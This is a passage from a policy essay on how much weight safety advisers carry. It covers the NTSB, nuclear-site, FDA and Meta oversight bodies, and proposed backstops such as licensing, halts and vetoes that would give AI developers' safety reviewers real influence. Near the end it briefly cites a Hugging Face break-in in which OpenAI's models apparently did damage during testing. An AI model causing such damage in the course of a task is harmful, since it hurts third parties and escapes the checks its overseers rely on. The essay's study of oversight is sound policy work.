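The Federal Railroad Administration's compliance rate depends on which recommendations are counted. In 2025 the NTSB closed five recommendations to the agency, all as acceptable, for a rate of 100%. Another 38 were still open with unacceptable responses. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) gives a journalism centre's finding that the agency had acted on only five of 81, or about 6%. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* used another measure for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations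 to the FAA since 2000 had either ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

Publicity can speed up the response to a recommendation. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. That March, the NTSB urgently recommended keeping helicopters off part of a route when planes were using certain runways, and the Secretary of Transportation acted immediately. The final investigation produced 50 recommendations in early 2026. But six months later, the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the safety gaps behind the crash.

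Restricting one helicopter route is much cheaper than putting new equipment in thousands of aircraft. One of the 50 recommendations concerned receivers that show pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In simulations, such a receiver could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. By the summer of 2026, the NTSB was asking Congress to merge two competing bills that would require changes like this.

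Regulators, like Congress, can require changes that the NTSB can only recommend. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB sent recommendations to both Boeing and the FAA. Boeing could decline the ones it received, but the FAA can order a manufacturer to make changes.

### Nuclear weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons. It can't fine the Department of Energy or shut anything down. But *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that Congress wrote the board's founding law so that the department couldn't easily ignore its advice.

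Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2286d. Board recommendations* (2023), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) publishes its recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy has 45 days, or 90 with an extension, to publicly accept or reject each one. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the DNFSB must repeat or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to six congressional committees. If the Secretary accepts, a plan for carrying out the recommendation is due within 90 days, and the work should be finished a year later. When the DNFSB warns of an imminent or severe threat to the public, the President decides whether to accept the recommendation.

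The Department of Energy's *Recommendation Documents* lists 63 recommendations from 1990 to 2023 and marks 60 of them closed. The list doesn't show which ones the department accepted, so the share closed isn't a compliance rate. One of the three open recommendations concerns facilities in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. It is open because the department refused it outright in 2019, arguing that its existing work already dealt with the problem and that more would be "unnecessarily duplicative", according to the notice in the Federal Register (2020). Savannah River Site Watch, a campaign group, said this was the first time the department had rejected a recommendation. If it is still the only outright refusal, the department has accepted at least part of 62 out of 63, or 98%.

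Acceptance can overstate how much weight advice carries. In June 2020 the Department of Energy said that it partially accepted a recommendation on its nuclear safety rules, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which had made the recommendation, described the same reply as rejecting most of it. The DNFSB revised and reaffirmed the recommendation a year later, and the department accepted it in September 2021, according to a notice in the Federal Register. The department may have changed its answer because the DNFSB had changed its request, or because a new president had appointed a new Secretary of Energy in the meantime.

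The department had completed 11 of its plan's 17 milestones by October 2024. It later told the DNFSB that three of the remaining milestones would be late (Department of Energy, 2026). Those three were still outstanding in July 2026, nearly five years after the department accepted the recommendation. Depending on the date, the recommendation could have been counted as refused, partly accepted, fully accepted, or accepted but not fully carried out.

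### FDA's outside advisers

FDA asks committees of outside experts whether to approve a drug or how to handle a safety problem. Unlike DMCs, these committees advise the regulator itself and usually meet in public. FDA's rules leave the decision entirely to the agency. By law, the responsible official must announce a decision within 90 days of a committee's advice or explain why there isn't one yet. The official must also record the reasons for the final decision.

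Two groups of researchers have compared advisory committee votes with FDA's decisions. In a 2019 article in *The Milbank Quarterly*, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015, covering all kinds of medical products. FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided.

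Daval and colleagues studied only drug committees, from 2010 to 2021, and reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023 that FDA's actions matched 88% of votes. For new drugs, FDA granted approval after 97% of the votes in favour and withheld it after 67% of the votes against. When FDA disagreed with a committee about a new drug in this study, it was usually the more lenient of the two. Even for a single agency, the rate and direction of disagreement depend on which votes researchers include.

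The 67% is the more useful figure for judging the committees' influence. Like a DMC's advice to continue, a vote to approve is easy to follow, because the manufacturer and often FDA's own staff already want approval. In November 2020, a committee voted 10 to 0, with one member uncertain, that the main trial of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was not good enough evidence that the drug worked. FDA approved it the following June.

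FDA can also avoid disagreement by not asking a committee for advice. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. If FDA doesn't consult a committee about a drug with a new active ingredient, the law only requires it to explain why in its decision letter.

In March 2025 FDA cancelled its vaccine advisers' meeting on the next season's flu vaccines and chose the strains without them. That September, George Tidmarsh, then head of FDA's drug centre, told KFF Health News that the agency wanted to move away from having panels vote on individual drugs. He considered them largely redundant now that FDA was publishing its rejection letters. Those letters explain why FDA refused a drug, but they can't show that independent experts would have refused one that FDA approved. FDA also held panels that year on subjects such as talc and antidepressants in pregnancy, but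 it picked the speakers and took no formal votes. With fewer votes, FDA has fewer chances to go against its advisers, so the share of votes it follows could rise even as they lose influence.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts, and pays for it through a trust. The company promised to carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta doesn't have to adopt but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

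In December 2025 the Oversight Board reported that Meta had consistently followed its rulings on posts and had implemented 75% of its more than 300 policy recommendations. The 75% seems to include recommendations that Meta has only partly implemented. The Board itself decides which recommendations count as implemented, and sometimes its only evidence is Meta's statement that it made the change.

A 2023 case showed the difference between the two powers. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had posted a video threatening political opponents with violence. The Board ruled that Meta must take the video down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts, and published its reasons.

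The binding promise may not have made the difference, because removing one video is also far less risky for Meta than silencing a head of government, which might lose it access to a country. Meta wrote the promise itself, and nobody seems to have tested whether a court would enforce it.

The duty to answer also depends on the Board having a chance to advise. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board criticized the company in April for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but they were already in force.

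### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| | What the recipient must do | Latest figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The Transportation Secretary replies within 90 days, with reasons for refusing | 82% carried out | Closed recommendations to all recipients since 1967, graded by the NTSB |
| DNFSB | The Energy Secretary accepts or rejects in public, and decides again after a rejection | About 98% accepted at least in part | All 63 recommendations, by the department's answer and not by what it did |
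| FDA advisory committees | FDA announces a decision within 90 days or explains the delay | 88% of votes matched | Votes by drug committees from 2010 to 2021, compared by outside researchers |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta obeys rulings on posts and answers policy advice within 60 days | 75% implemented | More than 300 policy recommendations, graded by the Oversight Board |

The Energy Department's 98% is the share of recommendations it accepted, while the NTSB and the Oversight Board try to measure action. The table therefore doesn't show that the Energy Department follows advice most often. An agency can accept a recommendation and then do nothing about it for years, so the Federal Railroad Administration might also score very high on the Energy Department's measure.

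The advice also differs in difficulty. FDA tends to call a committee when a decision is close, so some disagreement is inevitable. The NTSB tries to write recommendations that recipients can act on and whose results it can measure. Any adviser can get more of its advice followed by asking for less, and the table can't show whether any of them has done so.

Comparing responses to the same adviser in different circumstances is more informative. The NTSB got a quick response to urgent advice about one helicopter route and a slow one to expensive advice about the same crash. Meta followed the Oversight Board on Hun Sen's video but not on his accounts. In both pairs, the burden of complying differed along with other things, so neither isolates the effect of a deadline or a binding promise. But both suggest that this burden matters a great deal, which fits the difference between Pfizer's and Argos's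 responses to their DMCs.

### When advisers resign

Advisers whose advice nobody can enforce can still resign and say why in public. This worked most clearly at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Axon had an AI ethics board of outside experts, and in 2019 it followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers.

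That month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan for Taser drones in schools, although board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Smith paused the project three days later. The next day, nine members, a majority of the board, announced their resignations. Smith had already mentioned when he announced the pause that members were leaving, so their decision may well have influenced him. He also cited the wider public reaction, which was largely hostile.

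It helped that the members objected to one specific plan, had a recent vote to point to, and didn't depend on Axon for their careers. Axon also had no drone on sale, so it gave up little by pausing. But the members lost their say in what the company did next, including whether the pause would last.

The advisory committee's doubts about aducanumab had more influence on Medicare, which had to pay for the drug, than on FDA, which had asked for the advice. Three of FDA's advisers resigned over the drug in 2021. FDA did not withdraw its approval, but it narrowed the recommended use a month later. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, hurt the drug's prospects more by refusing to pay for it outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

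Two departures from AI companies in 2026 drew a lot of attention, but their effect is hard to trace. In one, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Speaking for himself, not for the company, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced any change because of the resignation.

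By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). Its recent decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra gave this some support. But a general reply was enough because the criticism, as reported, was also general. Axon's advisers had named a specific project that the company could stop, so outsiders could see whether it did.

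That month, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading AI companies. A large coordinated departure would be harder to dismiss than two separate ones. But it would also remove the people most likely to object to the next release, and a company could replace them with people who object less. Threatening to resign works better than resigning, and each adviser can resign only once.

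### What a duty to respond achieves on its own

A duty to respond makes refusals visible. Someone senior has to read the advice and sign an answer, and the public can check the reasons later. This is an improvement over clinical trials, where nobody can say how often sponsors refuse their DMCs' advice. The adviser can also challenge the answer. After the Energy Department refused the tritium recommendation, the DNFSB kept asking about the same facilities, and in 2023 it requested yearly reports on their safety improvements.

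But the recipient can meet the duty with a bad answer, accept the advice and never finish the work, or ignore the duty altogether. The Department of Energy missed the April 2026 deadline for its report on the tritium facilities. That month the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) wrote to the Secretary of Energy about this and other overdue items, and asked for a plan by May 30. The Secretary didn't reply. In July, the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the department had delivered none of the commitments on open recommendations that were due or overdue in the first half of 2026.

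The department had also denied eight of the DNFSB's requests for access, including several for meetings or reports that had long been open to its staff. The DNFSB called these access problems the most serious in its history. For example, it couldn't review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at a plant in Texas. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, it can advise only on the information it receives.

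The department's own account is less bleak, but it covers an earlier period. The department reports that in the year to September 2025 it gave the DNFSB more than 3,000 documents and completed 13 of the responses the DNFSB had required.

The Secretary's legal duties had not changed, but the DNFSB had lost most of its members. It is supposed to have five and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. According to GAO, after a year without a quorum it could no longer issue recommendations or hold hearings. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says* reported that only one member remained, Patricia Lee, who signed the July letter alone. The President nominates members and the Senate confirms them, so a government can suspend the duty to respond by leaving the seats empty.

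After an earlier dispute over access, Congress directed the two agencies in 2021 to agree in writing on what the DNFSB could see, and they signed an agreement the following year. The DNFSB says many of the new restrictions are inconsistent with that agreement, but it has no way to enforce the agreement except to tell Congress again.

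## Which backstops could give AI reviewers the weight of trial monitors?

A requirement to get approval before release would probably give AI reviewers the most weight, because a developer that needs permission gains nothing by rejecting its reviewers' advice. A power to halt a model temporarily could also give them a lot of weight, provided the regulator hears when developers reject that advice. The other backstops are mostly easier to introduce but would change leaders' incentives less.

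### A simple model of refusal

Suppose a company's leaders care only about money. Refusing advice then pays if the gain from going ahead (G) is larger than the expected loss from an enforcer such as a regulator, or G > p × q × L. Here p is the chance that the enforcer learns of the refusal, q is the chance that it then acts, and L is the loss it can impose.

The table applies this to the invented heart failure trial and to an invented AI developer. The figures are guesses that only illustrate the model. A successful drug would be worth $5 billion to the sponsor, but with 190 deaths against 150, the chance of success is about 0.4% at best, so continuing is worth about $20 million. The developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion and would lose $2 billion if it followed its reviewers' advice to limit a new model to vetted laboratories for two months. An enforcer could fine it at most 3% of its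 revenue, the limit in the EU AI Act.

| | Trial sponsor | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from refusing (G) | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Chance that the enforcer learns (p) | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that it acts (q) | 80% | 10% |
| Loss if it acts (L) | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Expected loss (p × q × L) | $360 million | $30 million |

If the trial sponsor refuses a safety recommendation, its expected loss is 18 times its gain, whereas the AI developer's gain from refusing is about 67 times its expected loss.

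The developer and the sponsor differ most in how much they gain by refusing, by a factor of 100. If the developer stood to gain only $20 million and nothing else changed, refusing would no longer pay. If it still gained $2 billion but faced the sponsor's odds of detection and punishment, its expected loss would rise to about $1.1 billion, and refusing would still pay. These figures are guesses, and others would give different results. If the delay cost the developer only $500 million, the sponsor's odds would be enough to make refusing unprofitable.

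A drug sponsor has little to gain by ignoring its data monitoring committee (DMC), because the evidence that worried the committee would also keep FDA from approving the drug. An AI developer may have more to gain by ignoring its reviewers, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon may still sell very well.

The model also fits Argos's refusal to stop its trial for futility. If deaths are equal in the two arms, a sponsor that still believes in its drug may see a 32% chance of success, worth $1.6 billion. FDA would seldom act against such a refusal.

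The model leaves out conscience, reputation and honest disagreement. Leaders who sincerely think their reviewers are wrong may not consider whether anyone will catch them.

### Approval before release

Some scholars want governments to license frontier AI as they license drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a system would be constitutional in the United States. Developers would have to make a safety case before they began building a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route in which developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval before starting a run.

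Requiring approval would put the burden of proof on the developer, as in medicine. The FDA can keep a drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous, and an AI authority could do the same with a model. In the example above, an authority that read the reviewers' objection and refused approval would eliminate the developer's $2 billion gain.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a milder version in its Advanced AI Framework, under which developers wouldn't need permission for each release. An agency would read their safety reports and the published reviews of outside evaluators. It could fine a developer, bar the developer from releasing more models until the problem was fixed, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. The agency could act if reports were missing or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the developer's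 assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe.

One of the framework's optional limits on the agency would give evaluators more legal force than a DMC has. FDA acts on its own view of the risk and treats a DMC's advice only as evidence. Under Anthropic's option, the agency could act against a dangerous model only after the developer or the evaluator had found the danger. This would make a lenient evaluator very valuable to a developer. Anthropic therefore suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

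Internal reviewers would gain less from Anthropic's proposal. An objection from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would reach the agency only if OpenAI put it in a report. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to submit their reviewers' written recommendations, much as the FDA can ask for a DMC's minutes.

The best objection to approving models one by one is that reviews would be too slow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that developers were already updating models almost weekly, and suggested regulating companies instead. If each review took 30 days, about four more updates would be waiting by the time the authority cleared the first. But the authority could review only models that were much more capable than earlier ones or had much weaker safeguards, which is when Anthropic would require a new public safety report.

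A shortage of experts is harder to overcome. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique of the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that this deadline rule would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete for staff with the companies it was evaluating.

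FDA has a similar default for the start of a trial, but no drug goes on sale just because FDA missed a deadline. The stricter rule makes more sense for a model whose release is hard to reverse.

Other critics suspect that large developers want regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Axios expected Anthropic's proposal to revive that accusation (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By August, the investor David Sacks was saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

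Anthropic's rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That would exempt most start-ups, but a fast-growing one would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leading developers.

### Notice of every refusal

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they responded. This comes close to requiring developers to give notice when they refuse advice, but it covers advice from the government, not from a developer's own reviewers.

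*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that companies record each important decision before acting on it, including any objection and the name of whoever goes ahead despite a warning. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary without the objectors' names. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

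Requiring AI developers to report when they reject a reviewer's recommendation would be stricter than the practice in American trials, where CTTI only recommends that sponsors report a refusal. The rule would need a clear trigger. For example, it could apply when a developer plans to release a model on looser terms than its reviewers recommended in writing, and require the developer to send the regulator the recommendation and its reasons for rejecting it ten days before the release.

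Notice alone would not deter the developer in the table. If the regulator always learned of a refusal but still acted only 10% of the time, the expected loss would rise from $30 million to $150 million, against a gain of $2 billion. Leaders might also try to avoid refusals by pressing reviewers for milder advice. But notice takes little effort, and a regulator can't halt a release in time if it doesn't know there is a problem.

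### A temporary halt

A temporary halt would be the AI equivalent of the FDA's clinical hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor order a short emergency stop, with a fast right of appeal. Only a separate independent body could extend the stop. In Anthropic's framework, an agency facing an imminent catastrophe could impose a restriction that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

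A halt combined with notice could change the developer's decision. Suppose the regulator always learns of a refusal and, 80% of the time, halts the release for the full two months and imposes the fine. The expected gain drops to $400 million, while the expected fine is $1.2 billion. The same powers would have little effect if the regulator received no notice and seldom acted.

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly halt a model without an AI licensing law. *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12. The department cited reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models worldwide.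 The government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

The order was faster than most clinical holds, but it lacked their safeguards, such as listed grounds and deadlines for the agency to explain itself. Politico reported that the restrictions on Anthropic might be illegal. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access. HSF Kramer's account does not suggest that the department acted because Anthropic had rejected a reviewer's advice.

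The best objection is that a government could use a halt to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already fighting the US government in court over limits on military use of its models. Even if that dispute had nothing to do with the order, outsiders can't easily tell when the power is loosely defined. Anthropic's framework addresses this by requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike and giving developers a fast route to court.

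Unclear rules can also make a voluntary system hard to refuse. An executive order that month invited developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement, but HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review is when export controls may follow. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework for these reviews. Reviewers can't use such a system to back their advice if they don't know what would make the government act.

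A regulator may also hesitate too long. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They suggest recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act, as well as its decisions to stop something.

### A second body whose consent is needed

Unlike DMCs, ethics boards can prevent a trial from starting by withholding approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a comparable body for AI, an independent team inside each developer that could stop any action on a short, published list. The list would include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

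The developers would pay into a shared fund, so none of them would pay its own supervisors directly, and no chief executive could dismiss the person with the power to stop a developer. As proposed, developers would not need consent before proceeding. If the team were too overworked to respond, a developer could therefore go ahead, whereas a clinical trial cannot start until an ethics board approves it.

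Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access without giving them this power. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators.

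OpenAI's pilot is more limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give them employee-level access. One assessor, Apollo Research, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee revealed that the chief executive had rejected the SAG's advice, Apollo might be able to say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

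Government pressure hasn't gone much further. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the agreement's terms as "police yourselves".

A contract with developers could be the first step in giving an independent supervisor real power. The best objection is that the first developer to sign would be the only one bound, and could fall behind the rest. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the supervisor's power take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, as some treaties do. They concede that a developer could still withdraw or move the work elsewhere if stopping were very expensive, so they think a lasting system will need a law.

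### A veto inside the company

A company could also bind itself by giving its own reviewers or its board a veto. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes one for a single national project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a human range of abilities. Any staff member worried about an imminent, extreme risk could trigger a first halt, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, staff would have to present a safety case to a board with legal authority over the project. The board could make reversible, lower-risk decisions by simple majority but would need a larger majority for more consequential ones.

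Private developers are far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk oversight at only three of 12 developers, and concluded that chief executives usually kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval for models above a certain capability level, which they think would be a relatively small burden.

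An internal veto copies almost nothing from clinical trials, where Korn and Simon's proposal to let DMCs decide has found few supporters.

Critics of binding vetoes can argue that vetoes would make reviewers timid. A SAG member can now say "I doubt this is safe" and leave the chief executive to weigh the cost. With a veto, the same doubt could cost the company $2 billion, and the member's boss would know who was responsible. The member might look for reasons to call the risk acceptable. Other members might become too cautious and block anything they could later be blamed for. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such reviewers to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing to treat the sickest patients.

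Anthropic's experience gives the first worry some support. Its earlier safety policy implied that the company would pause if a model reached a dangerous threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, partly because it feared falling behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave a second reason, that the threat of a pause or very costly safeguards had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic had a motive to find fault with the commitment it dropped, but the incentive it describes is real.

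Short halts would reduce the problem. If a two-month delay costs $2 billion, a three-day halt costs about $100 million, so it would be acceptable for a reviewer to be wrong more often. A different group could then decide whether to extend the halt. Reviewers would also need protection from dismissal, and later investigators should consider whether the reviewers weighed the evidence properly, not simply whether things turned out badly. None of this helps much if the chief executive still appoints the reviewers, as at OpenAI.

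The other objection is that a veto would blur accountability. After a disaster, the chief executive could say that the reviewers had approved the release, and the reviewers could say that they had only assessed the evidence they were given. OpenAI has already cited the SAG's agreement when defending a model. The company could keep responsibility clear by requiring the chief executive and the reviewers to sign separate statements before a release. The chief executive would answer for the decision to release, and the reviewers for their risk assessment. In medicine, the sponsor remains responsible for a trial even though an ethics board has to approve it.

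### Conditions set by buyers, insurers and investors

Organizations that pay for AI can demand safety reviews without waiting for a new law. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier AI systems that haven't undergone a recognized safety evaluation. Khan considers this one of the blueprint's more enforceable ideas, because the government controls its own purchasing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want insurers, investors, cloud providers and customers to make outside supervision a condition of doing business.

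Trial monitoring spread to drug companies partly in this way, through agencies that required a DMC for joint trials. A hospital network or bank could likewise refuse to buy models from a developer that didn't disclose when it had rejected its reviewers' advice. Buyers would need a common standard they could check, and enough of them would have to insist on it.

But buyers mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank wants a model that doesn't make bad loans or leak customers' data, and has less reason to reject an excellent model because someone else might use it to make a weapon. Insurers would care more about harm to others if they had to pay for it, but they can't cover the largest losses. Investors may prefer fast releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, which will be hard to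 pay for if it releases models slowly.

A government buyer may even discourage safeguards. HSF Kramer describes how the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict the government's use of its technology. The government then proposed contract terms that would let it use the AI tools it buys without restriction. A developer hoping for government contracts could reasonably conclude that it would lose business if it had too many safeguards.

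### Where the comparison with trials fails

AI reviewers have nothing like the stopping boundary that the heart attack trial's board used. Nobody can run a randomized trial that counts the catastrophes a new model causes, and the worst ones should be too rare to count anyway. Khan points out that there are still no accepted ways to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, or progress towards AI that improves itself. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although several of its proposals depend on the term.

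Without agreed thresholds, a regulator can't easily tell whether a developer rejecting a recommendation is being reckless or reasonably disagreeing, so it is less likely to act. Developers could partly solve this by committing to thresholds in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer publish which tests it must finish and which doubts it must resolve before taking the next major step. In the SAG example, OpenAI might have promised not to release a model to everyone if testers got past its refusals in more than 2 of 200 attempts. The result of 6 would then have ruled out that release, although OpenAI could have chosen a more lenient limit.

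Trial patients also agree to take part, and can leave if they learn of a new danger. The people a biological weapon might kill haven't consented to the risk and can't withdraw from it. This is a strong reason to give a public authority the final say, but it also means AI reviewers can't count on participants leaving to back up their advice.

Competition makes stopping harder for AI developers than for trial sponsors. Ending a harmful trial doesn't make a rival's drug more dangerous, but an AI developer can argue that pausing would let a less careful company take the lead. According to a statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Even developers that want everyone to slow down keep accelerating. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group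 says* reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

A national regulator could bind all the developers under its jurisdiction at once, which would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping. It could bind foreign developers only by restricting what they sold in its market. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that rivals have checked each other before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. But counting missiles is easier than judging how dangerous a model is.

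Another difference is that a sponsor needs permission before the first patient takes an experimental drug, whereas an AI developer can train a model and use it internally for months before releasing it. In *Send them in*, Leicht argues that governments may need to intervene long before a release, and therefore need people permanently inside the companies. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because OpenAI's models did the damage during testing. An authority that reviewed models only before release would have had no decision to make at that point. To cover such cases, a regulator would need to hear about reviewers' warnings during training and testing, and have the power to halt that work as well as the release.
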